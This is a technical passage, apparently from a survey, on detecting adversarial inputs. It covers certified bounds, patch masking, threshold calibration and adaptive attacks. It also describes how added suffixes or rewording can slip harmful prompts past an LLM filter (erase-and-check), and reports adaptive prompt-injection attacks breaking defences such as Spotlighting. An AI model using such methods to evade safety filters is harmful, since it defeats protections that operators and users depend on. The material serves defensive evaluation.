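Interval bounds can also limit the detection metric. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) does this for out-of-distribution inputs, which belong to none of the classifier's classes, such as a photograph of a chair given to a network that classifies digits. The metric is the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top class, and low confidence marks an input as suspicious. Classifiers are often overconfident on such inputs, and an attacker can raise the confidence further with a small change. The method computes an upper limit on the confidence over the l∞ ball around an out-of-distribution image and trains the network to lower that limit.

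The limit follows from the bounds on the scores. If U_i is the upper limit on the score of class i and l_j the lower limit for each other class j, the confidence in class i cannot exceed

1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(l_j − U_i)).

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and all its scores stay between −0.2 and 0.2 over the ball. The confidence then never exceeds 1 / (1 + 9 · e^(−0.4)), or about 14%. A detector that refuses inputs with confidence below 15% therefore refuses every image in that ball.

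The proof works for any metric that a network computes. If the whole interval for the metric lies on the suspicious side of the threshold, the detector rejects every input in the ball. If it lies on the other side, the detector accepts them all. If the interval straddles the threshold, the proof is inconclusive.

A proof of this kind cannot certify the detection of adversarial examples made from a benign image that the detector accepts. The ball includes the benign image, whose metric lies on the accepted side, so no bound can place the whole ball on the rejected side. The out-of-distribution proof avoids this problem because the system should refuse the starting image too. For ordinary adversarial examples, the proof has to show refusal only for the altered inputs that change the class, as in the refusal-class condition.

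A filter for malware or spam has only two classes, and its operator may care about only one kind of evasion: a harmful input that passes after a change. In that case, the builder can certify just the class that the filter refuses. Let g(x) be the filter's score, let the filter refuse x when g(x) > 0, and constrain the network so that g is convex. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes, so

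g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ ≥ g(x) − ‖∇g(x)‖ · ‖δ‖.

The filter therefore refuses every input whose l2 distance from x is less than g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖. For example, if g is x₁² + x₂² − 1, the filter accepts a disc of radius 1. At the point (2, 0), the score is 3, the gradient has length 4, and the certified distance is 0.75. The true distance to the disc is 1, so the certificate is sound but not complete. Computing the certified distance takes one forward and one backward pass.

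The certificate adds no refusals beyond those g already makes, but convexity restricts which inputs the filter can accept. If it accepts two inputs, it must accept everything on the straight line between them. Where harmful inputs lie between benign ones, the filter must either accept the harmful ones or refuse some of the benign ones. The accepted class has no certificate, so a small change may still turn an accepted message into a refused one.

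### Masked copies and patches

Norm budgets such as 8/255 do not apply to patches, which can change pixels by any amount. Almost all effective certified detectors for patches rely on masking, according to *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The defender chooses a set of masks so that at least one completely covers any patch of the stated size, wherever it lies. The system classifies the received image and a copy under each mask. It refuses the image if any copy's label differs from the image's own.

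Suppose every masked copy of a benign image gets the correct label, "stop sign". An attacker adds a patch, and the classifier now outputs "speed limit". One of the masks covers the patch. Under that mask, the patched and original images are identical, so the masked copy still gets the label "stop sign". Because this label differs from "speed limit", the system rejects the image. The argument works for any classifier and any patch content, and it requires no bound on anything inside the network.

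The defender issues certificates before deployment, using benign images with known labels. An image gets a certificate if the classifier labels all its masked copies correctly. After deployment, the detector does not need the original benign image, because it only compares the classifier's label for the image it receives with the labels for that image's masked copies.

The same rule makes the system refuse some benign images. If the classifier labels a benign image correctly but mislabels one of its copies, the labels disagree, so the system refuses the image and cannot certify it. The gap between clean accuracy and certified accuracy is therefore the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but the system refuses. For ViP, a leading masking detector, this gap was 9.1 percentage points on ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image. The full FPR is higher if the detector also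 refuses images that the classifier gets wrong.

Some masking detectors, including ViP and PatchCensor, guarantee detection only when an attack changes the classifier's label. This leaves a gap when the classifier already mislabels the benign image. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a cliff warning sign that a classifier labels as "no limit". The detector may reject the unaltered image because its masked copies receive different labels, but an attacker can add a patch that keeps the wrong label and gives every copy the same label. The guarantee does not cover this patch because the classifier's label has not changed.

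### Images whose masked copies disagree

An attacker can exploit the benign images that have no certificate. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a 50 km/h sign, but labels the copies under two of nine masks "100". If the attacker puts the patch where one of those two masks would cover it, the copy under that mask already has the wrong label. The attacker then only has to make the classifier label the patched image and its other copies "100" for all the labels to agree. Zhou and colleagues tried such attacks with patches 32 pixels wide. The attacks succeeded on almost all ImageNet and CIFAR-100 images whose copies disagreed with the correct label, and on more than a quarter of such images in GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs.

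The HiCert detector adds a confidence check. It refuses an image if any masked copy has a different label from the image, or has the same label with confidence below a threshold τ. It certifies a benign image if every wrongly labelled copy has confidence below τ.

In the example, let τ be 0.8 and let the two wrong copies have confidences of 0.55 and 0.60. If the patch lies under a mask whose copy is labeled "50", that copy keeps its label, which differs from the patched sign's label, so the detector rejects the sign. If the patch lies under the mask whose copy is labeled "100" with a confidence of 0.55, the attacker may be able to make all the labels agree. But the mask hides the patch, so the attacker cannot change this copy's confidence, and the detector rejects the sign because 0.55 is below τ. If that confidence had been 0.9, the proof would have failed.

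PatchGuard++, an earlier detector, uses a confidence threshold for the opposite purpose.

| Detector | Refuses an image if | Certifies a benign image if |
|---|---|---|
| Plain masking | A copy's label differs from the image's | All copies have the correct label |
| PatchGuard++ | A copy's label differs and its confidence is above τ | All copies have the correct label with confidence above τ |
| HiCert | A copy's label differs, or a copy with the same label has confidence below τ | Every wrongly labelled copy has confidence below τ |

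PatchGuard++ refuses fewer benign images than plain masking but also certifies fewer. HiCert certifies more than plain masking but refuses every image that plain masking refuses, and others as well. At τ = 0, HiCert is the same as plain masking, and at τ = 1 it certifies and refuses every image.

On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, HiCert reduced the gap between clean and certified accuracy from ViP's 9.1 points to 0.1. However, HiCert refuses all the benign images that gain a certificate, because each has at least one wrongly labelled copy. If the classifier labels the image itself correctly, the two labels differ, and HiCert refuses the image. If the classifier labels the image wrongly, the proof applies to the unaltered image too, and HiCert again refuses it. Certified accuracy for HiCert therefore does not measure how many images get an answer.

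Like the margin rule's full threshold, these certificates still protect against an attacker who starts from an image that the system would have refused. Before, plain masking could certify only one of the 8,751 ImageNet images that the classifier got wrong. Zhou and colleagues justify the extra refusals by arguing that safety matters more than usefulness in settings such as traffic signs and security checkpoints.

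### Two methods that check each other

A detector that refuses every image whose copies receive different labels can refuse an image because of a harmless patch. CrossCert, by Zhou and colleagues, compares two methods for recovering the correct label, one based on voting and the other on double masking. This comparison supports its "unwavering" guarantee that no patch of the stated size changes the label or triggers a refusal.

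The voting method classifies many copies of the image, each with only a small part visible, and takes the most common label. A patch can overlap at most Δ of these parts. In the worst case, it moves Δ votes from the correct label to another, so the result cannot change if the correct label leads by more than 2Δ votes. With Δ = 2 and five votes for "panda" against none for "cat", the attacker can change the vote to 3–2 at worst, and the answer is still "panda".

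The double-masking method applies a second mask to every masked copy of an image. Suppose the classifier labels the benign image correctly under every pair of masks. Given a patched version, the system looks for a first mask under which all the second-round copies get the same label. The mask that covers the patch meets this condition and gives the correct label. No other first mask can produce agreement on a wrong label, because one of the second masks covers the patch, and that copy gets the correct label. With nine masks, the method needs up to 9 single-masked and 36 double-masked copies.

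Plain masking conflicts with this recovery method because it refuses an image whose masked copies disagree, and the copies of a patched image usually disagree in the cases where recovery is useful. In its basic form, CrossCert instead refuses an image only if the two recovery methods return different labels. If both methods certify a benign image and agree on its label, they return that label for every patched version, so CrossCert refuses none of them, which gives the unwavering guarantee.

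CrossCert can guarantee detection even when only the voting method certifies the image, if the two methods agree on the benign version. Suppose the system outputs the double-masking label. If a patch changes that label, the voting label stays the same, and the system rejects the image because the two differ. The full version of CrossCert also certifies images that neither method can protect alone, provided no patch position lets an attacker make both methods output the same wrong label. In this version, the double-masking method raises a separate warning when it cannot guarantee its label.

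An image certified as unwavering is never refused, so the share of such images also limits the FPR. With the best shares reported earlier, the FPR is at most about 55% on ImageNet, 48% on CIFAR-100 and 21% on CIFAR-10. The actual rates may be much lower, because CrossCert can accept benign images that it cannot certify. In return for the added guarantee, CrossCert certifies detection for slightly fewer images than ViP and about as many as PatchCensor.

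### Checking every shortened prompt

Masking works because at least one copy contains nothing the attacker added. Kumar and colleagues use the same idea for text in a procedure called erase-and-check. It protects a language model with a filter that labels prompts harmful or harmless. The attacker takes a harmful prompt and adds up to d words that mislead the filter. (Real systems count tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

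If the attacker can add words only at the end, the system checks the prompt as received, then the prompt without its last word, and so on until it has removed d words. It refuses the prompt if the filter flags any version. Suppose d is 3 and the filter flags "Write a phishing email". An attacker adds three nonsense words:

| Version checked | Filter |
|---|---|
| Write a phishing email zx qq vv | Harmless |
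| Write a phishing email zx qq | Harmless |
| Write a phishing email zx | Harmless |
| Write a phishing email | Harmful |

The last version is the original prompt, so the system refuses the request whatever words were added. In general, if the filter flags a harmful prompt, erase-and-check also flags that prompt with any suffix of up to d words. The TPR on attacked prompts is therefore at least the filter's TPR on the same prompts without a suffix, which the builder can measure without running any attack. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful prompts that the filter misses or requests that an attacker rewords.

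The check also applies to benign prompts. With d = 3, "How do I kill a Python process" becomes "How do I kill a Python", "How do I kill a" and "How do I kill". The filter may classify the full question as harmless but flag one of the fragments, and the system would then refuse the question.

The FPR can only rise as the number of versions grows, because one flag is enough for a refusal. If the filter flags each version of a benign prompt with probability φ, and the system checks m versions, the FPR is at most mφ. If the flags were independent, it would be

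FPR = 1 − (1 − φ)^m.

With φ = 1% and a suffix of up to 20 words, there are 21 versions and the formula gives 19%. Real versions of a prompt share most of their words, so their flags tend to coincide and the FPR is usually lower. But shortened prompts can be more likely to be flagged than complete ones, which raises the FPR.

The number of versions depends on where the attacker may add words. The table assumes a received prompt of 30 words, up to three added words, and a probability of 0.1% per version:

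| Position of the added words | Versions to check | FPR if flags are independent |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 0.4% |
| In one block anywhere | 88 | 8.4% |
| Scattered anywhere | 4,526 | 98.9% |

For scattered words, the system has to try erasing every choice of up to three words out of 30 and run the filter on each version. The budget d therefore affects both the amount of computation and the refusal of benign prompts, much as ε does for the margin rule. A larger budget also covers the suffixes mentioned earlier that make a request harmless. Once d is at least four, erase-and-check refuses a request that the filter flags on its own, even if "Do not answer this" follows it.

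## Setting the threshold and counting the benign inputs it blocks

A proof that a detector catches attacks does not show how many benign inputs it blocks. Many builders instead decide what false positive rate (FPR) they can tolerate and choose the threshold to match. They usually compute the detection metric on a sample of benign inputs not used in training. If large values are suspicious and the target FPR is 2%, they set the threshold at the 98% quantile, the value that 2% of the sample exceeds. About 2% of later benign inputs will also exceed it, as long as they come from the same source.

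The procedure uses no adversarial examples, so it doesn't guarantee that the metric detects attacks. If the metric were a random number, the quantile threshold would still give an FPR of about 2%, but the TPR would also be about 2%.

### How closely a sample fixes the FPR

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It adds a small network that re-expresses the model's internal activations as a few active features out of 32,768. Its developers select the 256 features that respond more strongly to attacked images than to clean ones. The metric is the average number of these features active per part of the image. They set the threshold at the metric's 98% quantile on 100 clean images and write that this "ensures" a false positive rate of at most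 2%.

Their own results do not support this. They tested each detector on 100 clean and 100 attacked images and reported its TPR and its precision, the share of refused images that are adversarial. On medical images, three-layer SAEgis refused 92 attacked images with a precision of 94.8%, so it must have refused 97 images in total, 5 of them clean. A comparison method with the same calibration refused 7 of 100 clean images in each of two tests on everyday photographs. In all these tests, the calibration images came from the same collection as the test images. Across its nine such tests, three-layer SAEgis refused 20 of 900 clean images, or 2.2%. The quantile therefore gives about the intended rate of refused clean images on average, but the rate for a single threshold can be far from it.

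A calibration sample of 100 is small enough to explain such errors. Suppose k of the n calibration inputs lie above the threshold, and let t be the value that a share φ of all benign inputs exceeds. The FPR is greater than φ only if the threshold lies below t, which happens only if at most k of the sampled inputs exceed t. Each does so with probability φ, so, leaving ties aside,

P(FPR > φ) = Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) · φ^i · (1 − φ)^(n−i),

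where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. With n = 100, k = 2 and φ = 2%, the probability is 68%. The limit that the procedure supposedly ensures is more likely to fail than to hold.

Setting the sum to 5% and solving for φ gives the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, upper bound on the FPR with 95% confidence. When k is zero, the equation reduces to (1 − φ)^n = 0.05, and the bound is approximately 3/n. If a detector refuses none of 1,000 benign inputs, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. The Clopper–Pearson bound also holds when the builder fixes the threshold first and then counts k refusals in a fresh sample. It fails if the builder tries many thresholds or metrics on one sample and keeps the one that looks best.

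Conformal calibration corrects the average error of the plain quantile. If a new benign input comes from the same source as the n calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. With two of 100 calibration images above the threshold, a new image exceeds the threshold if it ranks in the top three of 101, which has a probability of 3.0%. The conformal rule sets the threshold at the calibration score with rank ⌈(1 − φ)(n + 1)⌉ from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. For φ = 2% and n = 100, this is the 99th score, and the detector refuses a new benign image with probability 2/101, just under 2%.

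This holds for any metric and any distribution of benign inputs, but only on average over calibration samples. An operator has one sample and one threshold, whose FPR may be higher. For 100 calibration images:

| Calibration images above the threshold | Average FPR | Chance that the FPR exceeds 2% | 95% upper bound on the FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (plain quantile) | 3.0% | 68% | 6.2% |
| 1 (conformal) | 2.0% | 40% | 4.7% |
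| 0 | 1.0% | 13% | 3.0% |

A test on 100 benign images is too small to show with 95% confidence that a threshold set this way blocks at most 2% of benign inputs. The builder needs at least 149 benign images with none above the threshold, or 1,000 with at most 12 above it.

Published bounds can be much looser than the binomial one. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, hide a neuron in a vision model that should respond only to a secret trigger image, so that an owner can recognise a stolen copy. A response to an ordinary image is a false positive. If n of m benign images set off the neuron, they bound its FPR by

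1 − sup_{ε>0} ((m − n)/m − ε) · (1 − 2e^(−2mε²)),

where ε is an allowance for sampling error, not an attack budget. With no false positives among 1,000 images, the formula gives about 5.9%, compared with 0.3% from the binomial calculation. Part of the gap arises because the formula includes the chance of an unrepresentative sample in the bound itself and has no separate confidence level. Treating the binomial calculation in the same way would still give only about 0.8%. The formula is always valid when the binomial bound is, but a builder who used it would need far more benign data to support the same claim.

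### Thresholds for each class and an "unknown" band

An overall FPR of 2% can hide a much higher rate for one class of image. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets a separate threshold for each class the classifier can predict. Its detector, intended for aircraft systems, makes 1,000 randomly altered copies of an input, all within a small l∞ distance of it, and counts how many keep the input's label. It treats a low count as a sign that the input may be adversarial.

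They calibrate with attacked images as well as benign ones. For each class, a program tries every combination of distance and threshold and keeps the one with the highest score, which is 0.3 times the share of benign images accepted plus 0.7 times the TPR. Under these weights, catching 3 more attacks in every 100 justifies refusing up to 7 more benign images in every 100. Nothing in the procedure fixes the FPR in advance, and the results for a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10 vary widely:

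| Predicted class | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | 99% | 1% |
| Ship | 96% | 12% |
| Airplane | 92% | 37% |
| Dog | 91% | 44% |
| Cat | 91% | 49% |

The average FPR over the ten classes is about 27%, not counting images the classifier gets wrong, which Katz and his co-authors removed beforehand. All the attacks, in both calibration and testing, came from PGD at a single size. An attacker who can choose which wrong label the classifier gives may aim for the class with the weakest detection, which on this network is "horse", with a TPR of 88%.

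Separate thresholds also divide the calibration data. To show an FPR below 2% for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a builder would need at least 149 benign images per class. The ImageNet validation set has 50 per class, so even a class with no refusals would have an FPR upper bound of 5.8%.

In a second version, Katz and colleagues use two thresholds. The detector accepts an input if its count is above the upper threshold, marks it as adversarial if the count is below the lower one, and otherwise labels it "unknown" and sends it to a person. The builder specifies a minimum precision for each of the two automatic decisions, and the program looks for thresholds that meet it. On the ResNet, the detector accepted 41% of benign cat images. The reported precision implies that it marked about 21% as adversarial, which leaves about 38% in the "unknown" band. The band reduces the number of images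 a person has to inspect, but a benign image in it gets no automatic answer. Marking the 21% as adversarial is a worse error, because nobody reviews those images.

"Certifying" in the title of *DEM* means accepting an individual output after a statistical test. The method proves nothing about attacks in general. Katz and colleagues state that their results as a whole do not meet aerospace standards. They cite guidance that limits the probability of an extremely improbable failure to 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. By the binomial bound, demonstrating that rate would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure.

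### How a threshold comes to block both kinds alike

However carefully a builder calibrates the threshold, it can separate benign and adversarial inputs only as well as the metric does. Suppose the metric follows a normal distribution for each kind of input, with the same standard deviation but different means. The distance between the means determines what a threshold can achieve:

| Distance between means, in standard deviations | TPR when the FPR is 2% | FPR when the TPR is 95% |
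|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 87% |
| 1 | 15% | 74% |
| 3 | 83% | 9% |

If the distance is 0.5, one builder could report a low FPR of 2% and another a high TPR of 95% for the same nearly useless metric.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* reports results for two detectors that refused few clean images but missed most attacked ones. The developers chose the features for one of them, SAEgis, with one attack, SSA-CWA, and tested them against another, M-Attack. Using a single layer of the model, SAEgis refused about 3% of clean images, close to its target, but only 35% of attacked ones. The plotted scores of the two groups overlap so much that the developers judged no threshold could separate them well. The other detector, a simpler one that compares the model's activations with average clean and attacked activations, refused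 no clean images and 4% of attacked ones. Calibration on clean data did not reveal either failure.

A builder may also tighten a working rule to catch a stronger attack. *DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) studies defences that run a classifier a second time with deliberate calculation errors and refuse the input if the answer changes. A weak attack leaves the image close to a class boundary, where a small error can change its class. A high-confidence attack moves the image further into the wrong class, and most of the defences tested detected fewer than half of the strongest examples. When errors were injected into VGG16 at a fixed rate, rates below 50% caught very few attacks. A rate of 100% caught most of them, but the FPR rose to 80% because large errors also change the classifier's answer on benign images.

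One solution is to vary the size of the disturbance with the classifier's confidence. An input classified with low confidence gets a small disturbance, and one classified with high confidence gets a large one, which a benign image usually withstands. The reported detection rates are 86% on VGG16 and 88% on ResNet50. A new metric can improve detection without a matching rise in the FPR, whereas moving the threshold on an existing metric always trades missed adversarial inputs against blocked benign ones.

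### A certificate for a different classifier

A metric can also fail because it measures a different model from the one under attack. Zhang and colleagues turned randomized smoothing into two detectors and tested them with an ordinary VGG16 on CIFAR-10, using 512 noisy copies per image and σ = 0.25. The plain detector rejects an image if its certified radius is below the budget. The conservative detector also compares the original (base) classifier's answer with the smoothed classifier's majority answer.

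| l2 budget | Plain rule, TPR | Plain rule, FPR | Conservative rule, TPR | Conservative rule, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38.5% | 46.0% | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| 0.1 | 53.0% | 60.2% | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| 0.3 | 95.8% | 96.0% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a budget of 0.1, the conservative rule blocks 95.0% of adversarial inputs and 93.8% of benign ones. The test included about 500 attacks, so the adversarial rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the difference could be due to chance. The plain rule blocks a larger share of benign images than of attacked ones, which is worse than blocking images at random.

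The plain rule's TPR is low because the certificate covers the smoothed classifier, while Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes the base classifier's answer. The earlier argument that a successful attack within the budget cannot have a certified radius above ε applies only to attacks that change the smoothed classifier's answer. Apart from rare sampling errors, the 47% of attacks that passed at a budget of 0.1 cannot have changed that answer. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, but it follows from their definitions.

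For example, suppose the base classifier labels a benign image "truck" and 90% of the noisy copies get the same label. The smoothed radius is 0.25 · Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 0.32. An attack of size 0.1 changes the base classifier's answer to "ship" but reduces the smoothed radius by at most 0.1, to no less than 0.22. The plain rule therefore accepts the attacked image at a budget of 0.1, and the system returns "ship". In general, the rule accepts every attack within ε of a benign image whose smoothed radius is at least 2ε. A system that returned the smoothed answer would still return "truck", but it would no longer be using the classifier that the detector was meant to protect.

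The FPR is also high because this VGG16 never saw noisy images in training, so it labels noisy copies inconsistently and even clean images get small radii. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network on noisy images, the plain rule's FPR at a budget of 0.1 fell from 60.2% to 21.4%. The TPR was still only 47.6%, although this test used PGD instead of the basic iterative method. Training on noise makes the radii larger, but they still aren't certificates for the base classifier.

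The conservative rule is harder to interpret because its description conflicts with the results. According to the text, the detector finds the images on which the two classifiers disagree, then refuses those with a radius below ε. That rule could never refuse more images than the plain one, but the reported results show many more refusals. The results fit a rule that refuses an image if either condition holds.

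With the high probability that smoothing allows, that version would catch every successful in-budget attack on a benign image that it would accept. Suppose it accepts an altered image z. The two classifiers then agree on z, and the smoothed class is the same at the original image x. If the attack changed the base classifier's answer, the two classifiers must disagree on x, so the detector would have refused x before the attack. Few benign images benefit, however. At a budget of 0.05, the conservative rule refuses 93.2% of clean images and the plain rule 46.0%, so on this reading the classifiers disagree on at least 47% of clean images. On the network trained with noise, the conservative rule refused 93.8% of attacks and 30.8% of clean images at a budget of 0.1. It refused attacks and clean images at nearly equal rates on the ordinary network because it was paired with a classifier that could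 not handle noise.

### What an operator can infer from a refusal

The TPR and FPR do not give the probability that a refused input is adversarial. That also depends on how common attacks are. If a share π of all inputs is adversarial, the share among refused inputs is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are successful adversarial examples. The table applies the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured at an l2 budget of 0.1. The centroid detector searches for a nearby point of high margin.

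| Detector and network | Adversarial, refused | Benign, refused | Adversarial share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing rule, VGG16 | 530 | 601,398 | 0.09% |
| Conservative smoothing rule, VGG16 | 950 | 937,062 | 0.10% |
| Conservative smoothing rule, VGG16 trained on noise | 938 | 307,692 | 0.30% |
| Centroid detector, VGG16 | 1,000 | 298,701 | 0.33% |
| Centroid detector, ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 35,964 | 2.7% |

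The conservative rule on the ordinary network refuses about 938,000 inputs. About 0.1% of them are adversarial, roughly the same share as among all inputs, so a refusal is almost no evidence that an input is adversarial. The rule stops 950 attacks, while refusing 93.8% of inputs at random would stop 938 on average. At one minute per refusal, reviewers would need more than 15,000 hours to find those 950 attacks. Under the plain rule, a refused input is slightly less likely to be adversarial than an accepted one.

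Even the centroid detector on ViT-B/16, with an FPR of 3.6%, refuses about 36 benign images for every attack. For half of the refusals to be attacks, the FPR would have to be about 0.1%, even with a perfect TPR. To show an FPR below 0.1% with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 3,000 benign inputs with no refusals.

The precision targets in *DEM* have the same weakness, because the formula behind them assumes equal numbers of benign and adversarial inputs. Under that assumption, a precision of 80% means the TPR is four times the FPR. If only 0.1% of inputs are adversarial, the same thresholds give a precision of about 0.4%.

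### Certified thresholds at large budgets

A recall-side certificate does not prevent this. At an l2 budget of 1.0, the fully certified margin rule on SortNet has an FPR of 95.0%. In the example of a million inputs, it would refuse all 1,000 attacks and 949,050 benign inputs, so about 0.1% of its refusals would be attacks, the same share as for the conservative smoothing rule.

A certified threshold must block more benign inputs as the budget grows, because its FPR is the share of benign inputs whose certified radius does not exceed the budget. Detectors that rely on local estimates follow the same pattern. On VGG16, the centroid detector's FPR reaches 99.7% at a budget of 1.0. On MNIST, where the digits differ clearly, the same detector on the small network LeNet-5 blocks only 1.0% of clean images at a budget of 0.1, 8.5% at 0.5 and 17.5% at 1.0. Its FPR then rises to 47.5% at 2.0 and 80.5%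 at 3.0. A budget that is modest for one data set can therefore be far too large for another.

With randomized smoothing, using too few noisy copies can push the FPR to 100%, whatever the images. The certified radius depends on a lower bound for p_A, the probability of the top class, and the number of copies caps that bound. Even if all 512 copies agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/512), or about 0.987. The largest possible radius is then about 0.55 with σ = 0.25 and about 0.28 with σ = 0.125. Zhang and colleagues do not state their confidence level, but these limits fit most of their results. With σ = 0.25, the plain rule refuses every ImageNet image at a budget of 0.6. With σ = 0.125 on MNIST, it refuses 1.5% of clean images at a budget of 0.1 and all of them at 0.3. However, with σ = 0.25, a few MNIST images pass even at a budget of 1.0, which is above the calculated limit.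 Using 100,000 copies would raise the limit for σ = 0.25 to about 0.95, but would take roughly 200 times the computation.

Zhang and colleagues advise the defender to choose the largest budget with an acceptable FPR. For the margin rule, which flags inputs with margins below a threshold τ, the defender can use benign data to set τ so that the FPR meets its target. The budget that τ certifies is then τ / (√2 · L) for the l2 norm. On SortNet, a budget of 0.1 gives an FPR of 10.5%, so a threshold set for an FPR of 2% would certify a budget smaller than 0.1. The defender can choose either the FPR or the budget, and the classifier then determines the other.

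## Choosing the attacks for the evaluation

The measured TPR depends on the attacks in the test, and the measured FPR depends on the benign inputs. Each of the tester's decisions about the attacks can make the same detector look strong or weak: which attacks to run, how much they take account of the detector, how large a change they may make, in which norm that change is measured, and whether to count attempts that fail to fool the classifier.

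Zhang and colleagues tested the Certifiable Taboo Trap (CTT), the detector that puts limits on a network's activations, at a loose and a strict setting. One attack took a single gradient step, and the other was PGD, which takes many small ones. These are the TPRs on CIFAR-10:

| Attack, budget | Loose CTT (FPR 6.4%) | Strict CTT (FPR 3.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single step, 0.04 | 93.6% | 93.1% |
| Single step, 0.02 | 95.7% | 96.5% |
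| PGD, 0.02 | 70.3% | 49.9% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 24.3% | 16.6% |

At a budget of 0.02, strict CTT refused nearly all single-step attacks but only half of the PGD attacks. At half that budget, it refused one PGD attack in six. An attacker with a large budget can still use any smaller change that works, so a test at one large size can overstate the protection. On MNIST, both settings refused every attack of either kind, so a tester who used only MNIST would have found no weakness.

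### Attackers who know about the detector

None of the attacks in that comparison was designed to get past CTT. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge about the detector. An attacker with no knowledge attacks only the classifier. An attacker with full knowledge has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, and looks for inputs that fool the first and pass the second. An attacker with limited knowledge knows how the detector was trained but doesn't have its parameters. This attacker trains a substitute, attacks it, and tries the resulting inputs on the real system.

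Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their developers believed, even when the attacker did not know they existed. All ten failed against an attacker with full knowledge of them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data sets.

One of the ten detectors, by Grosse and colleagues, gives the network an extra output class for adversarial inputs. (The certified detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues has a similar class, but with proven bounds on the scores.) On MNIST, the Grosse detector caught 98.5% of attacks aimed at the original network. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the network with the extra class, it succeeded every time, and the average l2 change rose from 2.05 to 2.26. The detector had learned to recognise the attacks in its training data, but an attacker could evade it with a change about 10% larger.

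An adaptive attack, which takes the detector into account, can also be too weak. The attacker needs a single objective that combines fooling the classifier with passing the detector, and Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious objective often made a detector look far more robust than it was. Tramèr notes that their re-test and another in 2020, by a group that included him, completely broke many published detectors.

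Evaluations of language-model defences have repeated the mistake of using weak attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that developers usually test against a fixed list of known attack prompts, or run a general-purpose attack with little computation and without adapting it to the defence. They re-tested 12 recent defences with adaptive attacks and found that none were robust. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority.

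Two of these defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text the model will read. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for language-model agents, the standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that revised its attacks based on the results succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. In a competition, over 500 participants found a total of 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

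Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. In their view, a defence that can be broken in 24 hours on a cluster of graphics cards is not secure. Their success rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because each defence was tested on the benchmark from its original paper or a similar one.

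A filter that refuses prompts needs the same kind of test as Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which change what the model reads without refusing anything. Erase-and-check, for example, gives no guarantee for harmful prompts that its filter misses. Testing on a fixed list of harmful prompts measures how often the filter recognises those wordings, but an attacker can reword a request until it passes. Even without such tailoring, switching to a different attack can expose a detector's weaknesses, as it did for the single-layer version of SAEgis.

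### An adaptive test of the local detectors

Zhang and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on their perturbation and centroid detectors. Because the margin rule rejects inputs with small margins, the attack used 100 optimisation steps to search within the l2 budget for the altered image with the largest margin in a wrong class. They compared it with the basic iterative method, an attack that does not take the detector into account.

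The TPR alone does not give the risk to the system, because an attack has to fool the classifier as well as pass the detector. The share of attempts that do both is

evasion rate = (share of attempts that fool the classifier) × (1 − TPR),

where the TPR counts only the attempts that fool the classifier.

| Data set, budget | Basic attack fools classifier | Adaptive attack fools classifier | Perturbation detector: TPR / evasion | Centroid detector: TPR / evasion |
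|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 20.3% | 26.1% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 78.5% | 98.5% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| ImageNet, 0.1 | 4.7% | 14.1% | 87.4% / 1.8% | 99.0% / 0.1% |
| ImageNet, 0.3 | 14.3% | 33.6% | 91.6% / 2.8% | 97.2% / 0.9% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 23.8% | 46.6% | 94.0% / 2.8% | 98.0% / 0.9% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 45.8% | 70.3% | 98.8% / 0.8% | 99.6% / 0.3% |

The table of adaptive results does not name the ImageNet classifier. If it is the ResNet-50 of the main experiment, the adaptive attack lowered the perturbation detector's TPR at a budget of 0.1 from 99.5% to 87.4%. In 1,000 attempts, the basic attack fools the classifier 47 times and also evades the detector about 0.2 times, while the adaptive attack fools the classifier 141 times and also evades the detector about 18 times. The adaptive attack therefore succeeds against both about 75 times as often,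 because it fools the classifier three times as often and, when it does, evades the detector 25 times as often.

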